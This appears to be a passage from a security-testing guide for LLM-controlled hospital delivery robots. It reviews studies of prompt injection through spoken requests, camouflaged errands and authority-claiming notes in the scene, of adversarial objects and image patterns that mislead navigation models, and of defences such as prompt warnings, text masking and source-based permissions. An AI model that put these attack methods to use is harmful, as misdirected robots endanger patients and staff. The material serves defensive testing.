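In Nagaraja and colleagues' diagram, the notice enters at crossing 6, where the robot observes its surroundings. The image travels over the wireless link to the server, and the text goes to the cloud LLM in the prompt. The altered plan returns to the server, which sends the new commands over the wireless link. The assessor can follow this route and look for a check at each crossing. If a fixed camera had captured the notice, the image would have reached the server at crossing 3 instead.

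In Liu and colleagues' scheme, $B_0$ would be the physical semantic environment, meaning real content in the scene that the robot reads correctly. $M$ is prompt injection, $P$ runs through the scene description, the plan and the commands, and $E$ is a delivery to the wrong room. If the visitor had instead put up a pattern that made the VLM misread a door number, $B_0$ would be perception and sensors.

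Because of this difference, the robot needs a rule about which sources may change its destination. A more robust vision model might resist the pattern, but it would read the notice at least as well as before. A filter for malicious wording would not solve the problem either, because a polite sentence can still be an instruction the robot should not follow.

Gong and colleagues put such attacks in the foundation model layer under "visual manipulation", together with the misleading patterns. This category doesn't distinguish a sign that the robot reads correctly from an image that it misreads. The choice of layer is also debatable, since the notice is on a wall and the model's files are intact. Their other labels are more useful to a hospital. They list CHAI, an attack that uses misleading signs, as targeting the planner during deployment and requiring no access to the system, so someone could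 try it on an ordinary working day without breaking into anything. Their governance layer also covers who is responsible for the missing tablets when the model, the robot and the cloud service come from different companies, which the other two maps leave out.

Liu and colleagues' classification is the best starting point for planning tests on a ward because it separates faults that need different repairs. Nagaraja and colleagues' diagram then shows where each repair could go.

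### Where the research is thin

Liu and colleagues also counted how much research covers each surface. Their collection runs to 15 August 2026 and contains 58 attack records and 61 defence records. A record can count towards several surfaces, so the columns add up to more than these totals.

| Surface | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|
| Models, training data and suppliers | 16 | 12 |
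| User instructions | 15 | 8 |
| Context and memory | 2 | 2 |
| Readable content in the surroundings | 10 | 5 |
| Perception and sensors | 29 | 20 |
| World state, such as positions and obstacles | 4 | 8 |
| Internal reasoning | 12 | 10 |
| Goals and task plans | 17 | 22 |
| Action, code and tool interfaces | 29 | 46 |
| Robot software, networks and cloud services | 6 | 2 |
| Messages between robots | 4 | 4 |
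| Movement control and availability | 5 | 18 |

Perception and action interfaces each appear in half of the attack records, while context and memory appear in only two. Liu and colleagues warn that these counts reflect what researchers have studied, not the risk to a working robot. They attribute the high counts for perception and action partly to the popularity of VLAs, which account for 25 of the 58 attack records, and partly to attacks on images and actions being easier to measure. The low count for context and memory may reflect a lack of research on such attacks.

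The counts are also a poor guide to where attacks begin, because they include surfaces that an attack reaches later. The 58 attack records carry 149 surface labels, about 2.6 each. Eight of the ten records on readable content also count towards perception, even though the readable-content category centres on attacks in which the sensor may be working correctly.

Defences cluster near the end of the chain, with 46 of the 61 records covering action interfaces. A check at that point can block a dangerous movement whatever caused it, but it can't remove a false entry from the robot's memory. The robot may therefore make the same bad plan on its next trip and stop again. Liu and colleagues warn that relying only on these checks can increase needless stops and reduce availability.

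World state has more defence records than attack records, but many of these defences use the robot's position and surroundings to judge whether a plan is safe and do not protect that information from forgery. If someone has swapped two rooms on the map, a plan checker that relies on the same map will approve a trip to the wrong room.

### The hospital's own map

The hospital has to add some entry points to Nagaraja and colleagues' diagram because it has 20 robots, takes spoken requests and buys its models from an outside supplier. Their analysis covers a single robot, concentrates on vision rather than speech, and leaves out poisoned training data and compromised model suppliers.

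Some entry points are also easier to reach than others. A visitor can speak to the robot or put up a notice without a password, but inserting a device between the camera and the onboard computer takes prolonged access to the machine. Nagaraja and colleagues also count well-meaning users as a possible source of harm, because a nurse, for example, may unknowingly pass on a malicious instruction.

The table maps these entry points for the illustrative hospital, assuming that its robots share a local server, a cloud LLM and a semantic map. The last column lists the service levels most directly at stake. Privacy needs a separate record, because an eavesdropper could learn which patients receive deliveries without delaying any deliveries.

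| Entry point | Who can reach it | Service level at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken requests and warnings | Anyone within range of the microphone | Task success, availability, reaction to real hazards |
| Typed requests | Staff, or anyone with a stolen login | Task success, availability |
| Signs, labels and screens | Anyone who can enter the corridor | Task success, path efficiency |
| Camera images and other sensor signals | Anyone who can place an object or aim light or sound at the robot; someone with prolonged access to its hardware | Reaction to real hazards, task success |
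| Semantic map and stored positions | Staff who edit the map; an intruder on the server | Task success, path efficiency |
| Task memory and retrieved documents | Anyone whose words the system stores; authors of the documents | Task success on later trips |
| Cloud LLM and the services it consults | The provider, the services' operators, an attacker on the network | Response time, availability of the whole fleet |
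| Wireless link to the robot | Anyone within radio range, possibly from outside the building | Availability, reaction to real hazards |
| Messages from other robots | Anyone who has taken over one robot | Task success, availability of the whole fleet |
| Models and software updates | Suppliers, maintenance staff, anyone who has compromised either | All five levels, possibly on every robot at once |

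## Testing and protecting the text that the robot may obey

The hospital robot's planner receives words mainly from requests that people speak or type and from text that the camera picks up on doors, notices, labels and screens. Only a few of these words should change what the robot does, so the assessor has to find out how reliably the robot tells them apart from the rest.

### How a description gains the force of a command

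Conventional software keeps commands and data apart. A delivery program with a field for the room number, for example, accepts a valid room number there and treats anything else as an error. An LLM planner usually has no such fields. As in Nagaraja and colleagues' model, the request and the description of the scene arrive in one prompt, and training makes the LLM likely to act on any sentence that reads like an instruction, whoever wrote it.

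A VLM planner processes the camera image and the request together, so words in the image can affect the plan directly, without a written description.

Developers often label each part of the input with a heading, such as one marking the human's instruction. Headings may help, but they are also text, and nothing in the software forces the model to respect them. Liu and colleagues call the underlying problem *semantic authority*. A robot needs to establish both what a piece of text means and what the text is allowed to change.

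The request channel is different because it is meant for giving the robot orders, so the hospital has to worry about who is using it and what they ask for.

### What people say or type

The early experiments tested attacks on the request. In 2024, Wen and colleagues examined LLMs that navigate through cities, including the effect of adversarial suffixes, which are strings an attacker adds to the end of a request to disrupt the model's answer. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) report in *A Study on Prompt Injection Attack Against LLM-Integrated Mobile Robotic Systems* that the defence by Wen and colleagues focuses on the words that matter for navigation.

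Zhang and colleagues, at the University of Western Australia, tested a simulated robot that had to find a red can in a room with walls, footballs and another moving robot. GPT-4o, an LLM that also accepts images, received a camera picture, a plot of distances from a laser scanner (LiDAR) and a human instruction. The team replaced 30% to 100% of a trial's instructions with hostile ones. Some were obviously malicious, such as orders to drive into something. Others, which the team called *goal hijacking*, were driving instructions that sounded reasonable but contradicted the task.

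The unprotected model flagged 19% to 33% of the obvious attacks and none of the goal-hijacking ones. The second result matters more for a hospital because an order to take the tablets to room 21 contains nothing suspicious. It is an attack only because it conflicts with the nurse's request.

Also in 2024, Robey and colleagues published RoboPAIR, which automates the search for jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues report that it induced unsafe behaviour in simulated and real robots, with different levels of access to the model. With automation, an attacker needs less skill in wording prompts, and a list of forbidden phrases goes out of date quickly.

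In *BadNAVer*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested five VLMs on vision-and-language navigation, using 400 routes through 72 scenes in Matterport3D, a simulator of indoor spaces. They wrote 200 harmful requests, divided equally among physical harm, invasion of privacy, property damage and misleading behaviour, and applied each to two routes.

The team delivered the requests in three ways. A direct attack replaced the normal route instruction with the harmful request. A second version put a jailbreak text before the harmful request, typically one that gave the model a role to play. The camouflaged version placed the harmful request after an ordinary route instruction, so that the two read like one errand. The team also tried two of the models on a physical robot, with five trials for each combination.

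| Attack | Simulator, average of five models | Lowest and highest model | Physical robot, two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 91.9% | 85.5%, 95.8% | 10 of 10 |
| With jailbreak text | 69.8% | 54.3%, 83.8% | 9 of 10 |
| Camouflaged | 92.6% | 88.3%, 97.0% | 7 of 10 |

Lyu and colleagues report an average success rate of over 90%. That holds for the direct and camouflaged attacks, but the average over all three attacks is about 85%.

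The jailbreak texts made the attack less successful. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the texts' conspicuous wording, which triggers the models' safety training, whereas a plain order to drive somewhere harmful contains little that would look bad in a chat. A supplier's demonstration that its model resists well-known chatbot jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that the robot is secure.

They also compared two model families at two sizes each and concluded that larger models are more vulnerable. This was clear for camouflaged requests, where the attack success rate rose with model size from 81.5% to 91.0% in one family and from 79.8% to 94.3% in the other. With jailbreak texts, however, the smaller models were more vulnerable in both families, so I would not choose a model by size on this evidence.

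### From an accepted request to a moving robot

According to Liu and colleagues, a malicious request has its physical effect only if the model accepts it, the plan serves it, and the robot can carry it out. An attack can fail at the last stage because the robot can't reach the place or lacks the skill, or because collision avoidance intervenes.

They propose separate success rates for the plan and for the outcome. If $p_i$ is the plan in trial $i$, $x_i$ the final state of the world and $G$ the attacker's goal, then over $N$ trials

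$$\text{P-ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[p_i \text{ serves } G], \qquad \text{E-ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[x_i \text{ satisfies } G],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a tester makes 100 unauthorised requests to deliver tablets to the wrong room and hand them over. The model accepts 90. In 60 cases it produces a plan that names the wrong room and uses skills the robot has. The robot reaches the wrong room 45 times, but the drawer opens only for a staff badge, so nobody gets any tablets. The attack's success rate is 90%, 60% or 0%, depending on whether the tester counts acceptances, plans or handovers. If the attacker only wanted to delay the medicine, the success rate is at least 45%.

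BadNAVer's figures mostly concern the first condition and part of the second. Lyu and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o-mini, for large-scale evaluation. Two human experts then rated 150 of the navigators' written "thoughts" and counted 128 successes, again about 85%. This supports the automatic scoring, but the experts had only written reasoning to judge, not completed movements.

The simulator could not have shown a collision because its navigator moves between fixed viewpoints, and the team only inserted the people and objects named in the requests into the images. The published results of the physical trials give the number of successes but not positions, speeds or contacts. With five trials per combination, chance could strongly affect those numbers.

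Results from ordinary navigation are another reason for caution. The systems that Wang and colleagues tested in real buildings completed 22% and 51% of harmless trips. These were not the systems given harmful errands, but it would be odd if robots that often fail on harmless trips could complete nine harmful errands out of ten.

Counting acceptances can also miss danger, because a model may refuse in words but still issue the commands. The third condition gives much less protection against some harms than others. Collision avoidance may stop a robot from ramming a patient, but it won't stop one from waiting outside a bathroom with its camera on. The rest of the robot also won't prevent a misdelivery, because it can drive to room 21 just as easily as to room 12.

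### What the robot reads

An attacker can put text in a robot's surroundings without interacting with the robot or being there when it passes. *CHAI* (2025) tested signs carrying instructions in ordinary language against agents for drone emergency landing, driving and object tracking. An optimisation procedure chose signs intended to work across many scenes, and the highest success rate was 93%. Printed signs also influenced the decisions of a model that controlled a small robotic vehicle.

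The 93% is a maximum, not an average over the three tasks, but it shows that text in a scene can change high-level decisions. PI3D, a 2026 study in Liu and colleagues' survey, extends prompt injection to three-dimensional environments. This is closer to the situation of a delivery robot, which approaches a notice from one side, so that the notice grows larger in its view and then disappears.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed results in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*. They photographed a robot arm's workspace from above. The workspace was a table with plastic fruit, three coloured baskets and a printed note below the baskets. They gave each photograph to a VLM with a command to put a fruit in the blue basket or to sort by a stated rule. The model returned the item, the basket and a sequence of steps. An attack counted as successful if this answer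 matched what the note's writer wanted.

The experiment ran ten trials of each combination of three models, three table arrangements, three forms of the command and 21 notes, for a total of 5,670 trials. One note was a harmless greeting. It never produced an attacker's outcome, which is good evidence that the content of the other notes caused the errors.

| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
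|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary label | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Replaces the sorting rule | 0–20% | 0–38% | 0–6% |
| Claims official authority | 57–80% | 63–80% | 6–13% |
| Contradicts the command | 20–40% | 23–47% | 5–9% |
| All attack notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

The ranges cover the three forms of the command. Notes that replaced the sorting rule worked only when the operator's command stated one. For GPT-4o and Gemini, notes of all kinds taken together also succeeded most often with this command, the most explicit of the three. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that a stated rule gives the note something to overwrite. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that longer and more careful instructions will make the planner safer.

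The overall percentages depend heavily on which notes the team chose. Five of the 20 attack notes were ordinary-looking labels that never worked, and without them the attack success rate against GPT-4o would be 36%. The team also used settings that make a model's answers nearly repeatable, so ten trials of one combination of model, picture and command are much closer to one observation than to ten. There were 567 such combinations.

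In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. Samarakoon and colleagues describe this as knowing deference, which seems too strong to me. The required answer format put the explanation after the choice of item and basket, so the model may have been justifying a choice it had already written. The result is still useful because testers can search explanations for references to text in the scene.

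Their account of Qwen is harder to accept. They argue that attacks on it rarely succeed because it pays little attention to text, and that it complies whenever it mentions a note. But they also report that Qwen rejected the note in its explanation in 20.2% of failed attacks. That is roughly 345 rejections against 90 successful attacks, so Qwen complied about a fifth of the time when it mentioned a note, compared with about 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o. Qwen often didn't mention the note, but when it did, it seems to have been better than the other two models at rejecting it.

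Liu and colleagues list this experiment as a real-robot study, but the models judged photographs and no arm moved, so it did not test all three conditions. The results concern only the plan. An arm can easily put a plastic banana in the wrong basket, so many of these plans would probably have worked. However, a note lying flat under a fixed camera is much easier to read than one on a corridor wall, so none of these percentages is an estimate for the ward.

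### Telling the model to be careful

*Prompt hardening* means adding a warning to the model's standing instructions. Samarakoon and colleagues told the models to ignore instructions in the scene and follow only the operator. They also tested a second defense, which asked the same model in a separate call whether its plan matched the command. A third used software to find and cover all text in the image before the model received it. The table gives the attack success rates that remained with these defenses in place.

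| Protection | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second call to the same model | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Text covered | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Adding a warning takes almost no effort, and it was nearly enough for two of the models. With GPT-4o, two of the notes still succeeded in every trial when the command stated a sorting rule. An attacker needs only one note that works, so the average of 6.7% understates the risk. The hospital also has to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model, because the same warning had different effects on these three.

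Covering the text worked perfectly, but the task required no reading. A delivery robot that can't read "12" on a door loses a useful check on its position. Samarakoon and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also mention medication labels. One possible compromise, which their experiment did not test, is to cover the text in the image the planner receives and have a separate text reader pass on only the door numbers that appear in the hospital's list of rooms.

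### The Western Australia framework

The University of Western Australia team combined a warning with other protections. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, describe a framework with three parts:

- Prompt assembly puts the task, the images and the human instruction into a fixed format. It warns the model that the instruction may come from an attacker and requires it to report whether it has detected an attack.
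- State management gives the model its previous command and the result, so that it can take account of what has just happened.
- Safety validation is ordinary code that checks each forward movement before the robot makes it.

For a movement of length $d$, the validation rule is

$$\ell(\theta) - |d| \ge m \quad \text{for every } \theta \in [-r, r],$$

where $\ell(\theta)$ is the LiDAR distance at angle $\theta$ from the robot's heading, $r$ sets the width of the area it checks and $m$ is the safety margin. If a movement fails the test, the model tries again, up to three times, and then the mission ends. The rule treats turning and stopping as inherently safe.

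The team reports a 30.8% improvement under injection. This is an average of relative changes in several quite different measurements, not a 30.8% drop in successful attacks. The same figure already appears in the 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, which shows how they calculated it. Precision, the share of flagged instructions that really were attacks, improved by 51.9%. Recall, the share of attacks that the model flagged, improved by 28.1%, and a score that combines the two improved by 31.4%. The average of these three improvements is 37.1%.

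For performance, the team took a 99.9% improvement in a mission score, subtracted a 2.9% increase in the amount of text processed and a 23.9% increase in response time, and divided by three. The result is 24.4%. Averaging this with 37.1% gives 30.8%.

The protected robot was compared with an unprotected version of the same simulated robot, but the two papers describe the unprotected version differently. In the 2024 paper, the defence consisted of the warning and the attack report, while state management and safety validation were part of the basic system. In the 2025 paper, the baseline lacks all four. It is therefore unclear how much each part contributed to the 30.8%. The formula is also a problem because it divides by the unprotected score, and the unprotected detection scores for goal hijacking were all zero.

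The separate measurements from the 2025 paper are more informative.

| Measurement | No attack | Obvious attacks, without and with protection | Goal hijacking, without and with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | – | 25%, 30% | 0%, 32% |
| Mission score | 0.50 | 0.22, 0.50 | 0.13, 0.23 |
| Response time | 4.7 s | 5.6 s, 6.6 s | 5.6 s, 7.1 s |

Even with the protections, the model missed about seven attacks in ten, yet the mission score recovered completely under obvious attacks. Much of that recovery must have come from something other than detection, perhaps the validation rule or a tendency by the model to ignore bad instructions without reporting them. The weaker recovery under goal hijacking fits this explanation, since a LiDAR check does not stop a robot from turning away from its target.

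The mission score gives partial credit for incomplete trials, so it is not a success rate. A completed trial scores 1, one that runs out of time scores up to 0.6, and one that ends in an accident or repeated invalid commands scores up to 0.3. A score of 0.50 could in principle come from a set of trials in which the robot never reached the can.

Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on a physical Pioneer robot with foam blocks as obstacles. The protections raised the mission score from 0.36 to 0.50 under obvious attacks and from 0.25 to 0.32 under goal hijacking, while response time grew by only about 1%. This suggests that the protections also help outside the simulator, though the trials used only one fixed layout.

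The paper's other headline figure, a 325% improvement in complex environments, reflects the low baseline more than the framework's performance. With moving obstacles, for instance, attack detection rose from 0.02 to 0.44. This is a real gain, but the relative increase is 2,100%, and a few values like this can dominate an average.

The framework looks like a sensible minimum for the hospital against crude orders, but a weak defence against plausible ones. Its response times exceed the illustrative target of 3 seconds, as do those of the unprotected system. Because three rejected movements end the mission, an attacker who can't cause a collision may still be able to cancel a delivery.

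### Labelling sources and limiting their power

A stronger approach is to decide in advance what each source may change. Liu and colleagues recommend labelling every piece of information with its source, the identity behind it, its level of authority, the time, and the decisions it may influence. If these labels are only text in the prompt, they are another form of prompt hardening. They are much more useful when ordinary software outside the model stores them and enforces the limits they set.

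For the illustrative hospital, the limits might look like this.

| Source | May do without further approval | May not do |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse who has logged in | Set a destination on the wards that the account covers | Change the robot's safety rules |
| Unidentified voice | Stop the robot or ask it to move aside | Set or change a destination |
| Door sign | Confirm arrival if it agrees with the map | Alter the map |
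| Closure or hazard notice | Make the robot slow down or take another route to the same room | Change the destination or open the drawer |
| Any other text in view | Nothing | Change the plan |

The software stores the destination when the nurse makes the request. If the planner later produces a different one, the software looks for a new request from someone with the authority to make it, and if there is none, the robot keeps the old destination or asks the staff. The visitor's notice from the previous section would then fail even if the VLM read it perfectly and the planner believed every word. (Independent checks of the whole plan need more than this one comparison.)

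A false closure notice can still send the robot on a detour, and a false spoken safety alert can stop it. If someone swaps two door signs, the robot should notice that they don't match the map, but it will still need help to continue.

Hospitals have genuine notices about wet floors and closed lifts, and a robot that ignores every sign is neither safe nor very useful. *CHAI* cites a similar problem with autonomous cars, which struggle when road workers use signs to direct traffic. According to the same paper, blocking text or requiring authentication for outside instructions works only in tightly constrained settings, and an agent has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and mission. I think a hospital delivery is constrained enough for a firm rule about destinations, even if a public street isn't. Liu and colleagues present this kind of control as a direction for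 future research, and it has less experimental support than covering text, but I would still put it first.

Authenticating users makes the top row of the table enforceable. A badge or login lets the software connect a request with a person and their permissions, and it leaves a record to check if tablets go missing. Kim and colleagues wrote their clinicians-only rule into the model's instructions, but code that checks the user's account would apply the rule however persuasive the request was.

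Authenticating users does not protect the robot from malicious text on a notice, or from malicious text that a nurse passes on unknowingly. A thief with a nurse's badge would also have the nurse's permissions. This is a good reason to keep those permissions narrow and to run tests like BadNAVer's from an authorised account, because most of BadNAVer's requests would be just as harmful coming from staff.

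### What the tester should record

Each trial needs enough detail for another person to repeat it and to see where the attack stopped. The tester should keep:

- the exact text and how it reached the robot, in a restricted file, since a working attack is itself sensitive;
- the versions of the model, its standing instructions and any filters;
- what the attacker needed, such as a login, knowledge of the model or a minute alone in the corridor;
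- for signs, the distance, angle, lighting and time in view;
- whether the model accepted the text, what plan it produced, which commands the software executed and where the robot ended up;
- the delay, and whether the text affected any later trip.

For a baseline, the tester should run the same trip with no added text and with a harmless notice in the same place. The tester should also record whether the robot completed its original task, separately from whether the attacker achieved their goal. For example, if a notice meant to send the robot to room 21 leaves it stuck at the lift, the attacker's goal has not been met, but the patient still doesn't get the medicine.

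Testers should also test each protection with genuine messages. If the robot rejects a nurse's corrected room number or drives past a real closure notice, they should count that against the protection, just as they count a needless stop against the robot.

If a notice works on one trip in ten, a tester has about a 4% chance of seeing no successes in 30 independent trips. Thirty trips without a success are fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 10%, but poor evidence that it is below 1%. Repeating an identical picture thirty times gives much weaker evidence, so the tester should vary the wording, the position and the time of day.

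Testers can begin physical trials with the robot's wheels disabled to find out which texts change its plan, then repeat those that do with the robot moving. Liu and colleagues advise low speed, soft targets and an independent emergency stop for dangerous tests. An empty box in the drawer is enough to test for misdelivery.

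## Testing and protecting vision and maps

Rules about who may change a destination don't help when the robot misidentifies its surroundings. For example, an authorised nurse might send a robot to the linen trolley, but the robot could drive to a chair because its VLM has mislabelled the chair as the trolley. Checking instructions wouldn't catch this error because the nurse's instruction was valid.

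### How a wrong label moves the goal

Lee and colleagues' semantic map holds a written record for each stopping point. A denser kind of map divides the floor into a grid. As the robot explores, its software combines colour images with depth readings to locate each object. A VLM converts the picture of the object into a *feature vector*, a list of numbers that represents what the picture shows, and the software stores the vector in the grid cells for that location. The VLM also converts words into vectors, and it is trained so that the vector for "chair" is close to those for pictures of chairs.

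When a request names an object, the software compares the vector $t$ for its name with the vector $m_c$ in every cell $c$ and chooses the best match:

$$c^* = \arg\max_c \cos(m_c, t).$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The selected cell $c^*$ becomes the robot's goal.

Suppose the real linen trolley scores 0.62 and an altered chair in another corridor scores 0.81. The software picks the chair, and the robot drives to it. The false entry can also stay in the map after someone removes the chair, until a robot scans that spot again. If all 20 hospital robots share the map, that entry can misdirect any of them.

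A false label can also hide an object. If the VLM labels the only linen trolley as a table, the robot may search until it runs out of time, or choose the next best match.

A destination such as Room 12 is safer if staff entered its coordinates by hand, as Kim and colleagues did for their robot, because the software then looks up a fixed position that VLM scores cannot change. The assessor should therefore start by listing which destinations have approved coordinates and which ones the robot finds by appearance.

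### An object built to be misread

Xie and colleagues call their attack Adversarial Object Fusion, or AdvOF. It takes an ordinary object in a scanned building and searches for small changes that make a VLM give it a false label. In slightly simplified form, the search solves

$$\min_{O'} \; L_{3D}(O', O) + \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\,w_v \, L_{2D}(O'_v, T)\,\big],$$

where $O$ is the original object, $O'$ the altered one, $O'_v$ its image from viewpoint $v$, and $T$ the false label.

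The first part, $L_{3D}$, grows as the altered object differs more from the original in colour or shape, so it keeps the chair recognisable to people. The second part, $L_{2D}$, falls as the VLM's vector for the object gets closer to its vectors for a picture of the false target and for the target's name. It also penalises changes to the background's vectors, so that neighbouring objects keep their labels. The weight $w_v$ gives close, complete views more influence than distant or partial ones.

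Viewpoints matter because a robot sees an object from many sides as it drives past. Xie and colleagues compared AdvOF with attacks designed for single images. In one example, the VLM originally labeled an object "chair" with a confidence of 0.44. Noise across the whole image lowered that confidence only to 0.41. A patch lowered it to 0.13, but such patches stopped working from new viewpoints. AdvOF made the VLM label the object "table" with a confidence of 0.81.

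The team tested four navigation agents in Habitat, a simulator that uses scans of real buildings. VLMaps builds a grid map of the kind described above, and CLIP-Fields stores similar features in a learned model of the scene. CoW searches for named objects without task-specific training, while ORION talks with the user as it looks for a personal belonging. For each agent and dataset, the team ran 2,000 trips, using 20 scenes, ten objects per scene and ten instructions per object. A trip succeeded if the agent stopped within one metre of the target.

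AdvOF disrupted navigation more than four earlier attacks did when the attacker had access to the agent's VLM, measured mainly by success rate and success weighted by path length (SPL). Trips that did not involve the altered objects went almost normally. A hospital that monitors only its fleet's average success rate could easily miss such an attack.

The paper's attack success rate counts false labels, not how often a robot arrives at a place the attacker chose. The navigation measures record whether the agent missed the right object. A miss is enough to delay a delivery, but an attacker who wants to collect the delivery needs the robot to arrive at a chosen place.

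AdvOF transferred well between closely related systems. When an object created against one image encoder (the part of the VLM that produces the vectors) was tested on another from the same family, the effect fell by at most 25.0%. Moving to other scenes with the same objects reduced the effect by at most 7.9%. The effect fell much more when the attacker had to create the object against a substitute whose VLM differed from the target agent's, although it remained comparable to that of earlier attacks with full access. Keeping the name of the VLM secret may therefore make the attack harder, but it is not a reliable defence.

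### A wrong first goal spoils the later ones

Many requests contain several goals, such as collecting linen from the trolley and then taking it to the sluice room. Xie and colleagues altered objects at different positions in the sequence. Altering the first object made the agent much less likely to reach the later goals, because it ended up in a different part of the building. Altering the last object had little effect beyond the goal involving that object.

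The earlier leg-by-leg calculation assumes that each leg succeeds or fails independently, but a false first goal can make later legs more likely to fail. If every leg succeeds 95% of the time in normal use but a false first goal lowers the second leg's success rate to 50%, multiplying the normal rates greatly overestimates the overall success rate. The tester should place an altered object on the first leg and measure the success rate of each later leg separately.

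The size of the effect depends on how the robot recovers. A robot that has to explore to find its next goal is affected more than one that knows its position and has approved coordinates for the sluice room. The second robot can still reach the room, though it may arrive without the linen.

### What the study says about service quality

Xie and colleagues emphasise service quality but measure only success rate, SPL, the share of correct decisions at each sub-goal, labelling accuracy and attack success rate. The first two correspond to the top rows of the hospital's requirements sheet. The experiments do not measure response time or availability, so they support a claim about navigation quality but not the broader one about service quality.

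To estimate lost availability, the hospital also needs to know how long a failed trip keeps a robot out of service. Suppose the fleet makes 600 trips a day and 5% of them depend on the altered object. If all 30 fail and staff need six minutes to recover each robot, the attack causes 180 minutes of downtime, out of the 192 that the hospital allows. If each robot gives up by itself and is ready again after one minute, the downtime is 30 minutes, even though the success rate is the same.

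The study also did not test the attack on a physical object. Its threat model assumes that someone could paint or 3D-print the object, but the team replaced the object's image and depth data in the simulation and then rebuilt the semantic map. Paint may not reproduce the computed colours, and a real camera adds blur and glare. When the team applied shear, rescaling, noise and brightness changes to the images, the attack still mostly worked, though shear and noise weakened it most. This makes a physical attack plausible, but the study does not estimate how well it would work.

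### Changing the pictures instead of the object

*Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems* (Islam, Salman and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier attack on the photographs stored by LM-Nav, an outdoor robot navigation system. LM-Nav represents its surroundings as a graph of connected places, each with a front and a rear photograph. An LLM extracts landmarks from the instruction, and a VLM scores how well each photograph matches each landmark. The planner then looks for a route with a high total score and a low travel cost.

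Islam and colleagues altered a small number of these photographs too slightly for people to notice. The changes raised the scores of photographs along the attacker's route for the requested landmarks and lowered the scores of competing photographs elsewhere, so the planner treated the attacker's route as one that passed every landmark. The team tested ten routes in each of two graphs, which had 241 and 278 places. The attacker must be able to change files on the robot or its server, so a visitor with access only to the corridor could not carry out this attack.

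*Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks* (2024) describes a second attack, a white-box method that optimises the surface of a 3D object to steer an agent that sees it. The attack worked on new instructions in the same scene, so the attacker does not need to know the exact words of the next request. The paper's *Supplementary Material* (2025) lists 273 attack cases on one dataset, with 68 objects in 39 environments, each case optimised separately. The attack targeted HAMT, a model trained for vision-and-language navigation, whereas AdvOF targets general VLMs that several kinds of robot can use.

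*AdvNav* (Li and Jiang, 2026) removes the need for white-box access. It adds a smooth pattern, similar to fog or dust on a lens, to every image that the agent receives during a trip. It tests ten patterns at a time, keeps and recombines the most damaging ones, and repeats this for up to 20 rounds. The search is guided by the agent's final position, the length of its route and the probabilities it assigns to each possible movement. These probabilities allow the search to progress even when the agent still completes the trip, because they show whether a wrong turn has become more likely.

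The tests covered 2,349 instructions with HAMT and 165 with MapGPT, an agent that passes images to a general model and acts on its answer. MapGPT ran with two such models, Qwen3-VL and the older GPT-4V. The table gives the share of normally successful trips that failed under each of the four image changes, all of which the attackers tuned.

| Image change | HAMT | MapGPT with Qwen3-VL | MapGPT with GPT-4V |
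|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 7.67% | 48.60% | 55.26% |
| Black patch | 38.74% | 17.78% | 27.40% |
| Random noise | 19.10% | 58.76% | 76.92% |
| AdvNav pattern | 49.70% | 65.96% | 87.30% |

Simple noise exposes much of MapGPT's weakness, and AdvNav adds only 7 to 10 percentage points. HAMT performs worse with a black patch, and MapGPT with changes to the whole image, so testing only one kind of disturbance could make either agent look much safer than it is.

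Chance may have inflated the MapGPT figures. With 165 instructions, a rate of 87.30% is possible only with 55 failures out of 63 trips or 110 out of 126, while 76.92% is possible only if the total is a multiple of 13. The number of normally successful trips must therefore have differed between these two tests, which suggests that MapGPT does not always get the same result when it repeats a trip. If an undisturbed trip fails by chance 5% of the time, at least one failure has a probability of about 40% in ten attempts and is almost certain in 200. Li and Jiang report no control in which they repeated the undisturbed trips equally often, which a hospital test should include.

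Their black-box attacker also has more access than a visitor would. To tune a pattern for one instruction, the attacker must run the same trip repeatedly, read the movement probabilities and replace the camera images. An attacker could replace the images through a compromised camera connection, but Li and Jiang changed them only in simulation. For a hospital, their results are more useful as a warning about dirty lenses and poor images than as an estimate of what a visitor could do.

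*Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (2025) describes another black-box attack, which changes the lighting of a whole indoor scene. The paper argues that errors caused by strange textures matter little in practice because robots rarely encounter such textures. That is fair for accidents, but an attacker can deliberately place a strange texture where the robot will see it. The hospital has to test both textures and lighting, since lighting also changes every evening without any attacker.

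### Models that turn images straight into movements

In a VLA, a false visual impression can affect the robot's movement without first producing a wrong label or a wrong cell on a map. The experiments here are on robot arms, so they are most relevant to a robot that loads its own drawer or hands over the tablets.

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) developed the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA) in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*. EDPA optimises a patch to push the model's vectors for the patched image away from those for the clean image, and to disturb the match between the image and the words of the instruction. Earlier patch attacks needed every internal value of the vision-language-action (VLA) model, but EDPA needs only those of its encoders. A VLA model that uses a published encoder could therefore be easier to attack.

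Xu and colleagues report that EDPA substantially increased task failures in LIBERO, a robot manipulation simulator, and that OpenVLA was the least robust of the models they tested. EDPA's adversarial patches appeared in simulated camera images, so the results do not show how printed patches would perform.

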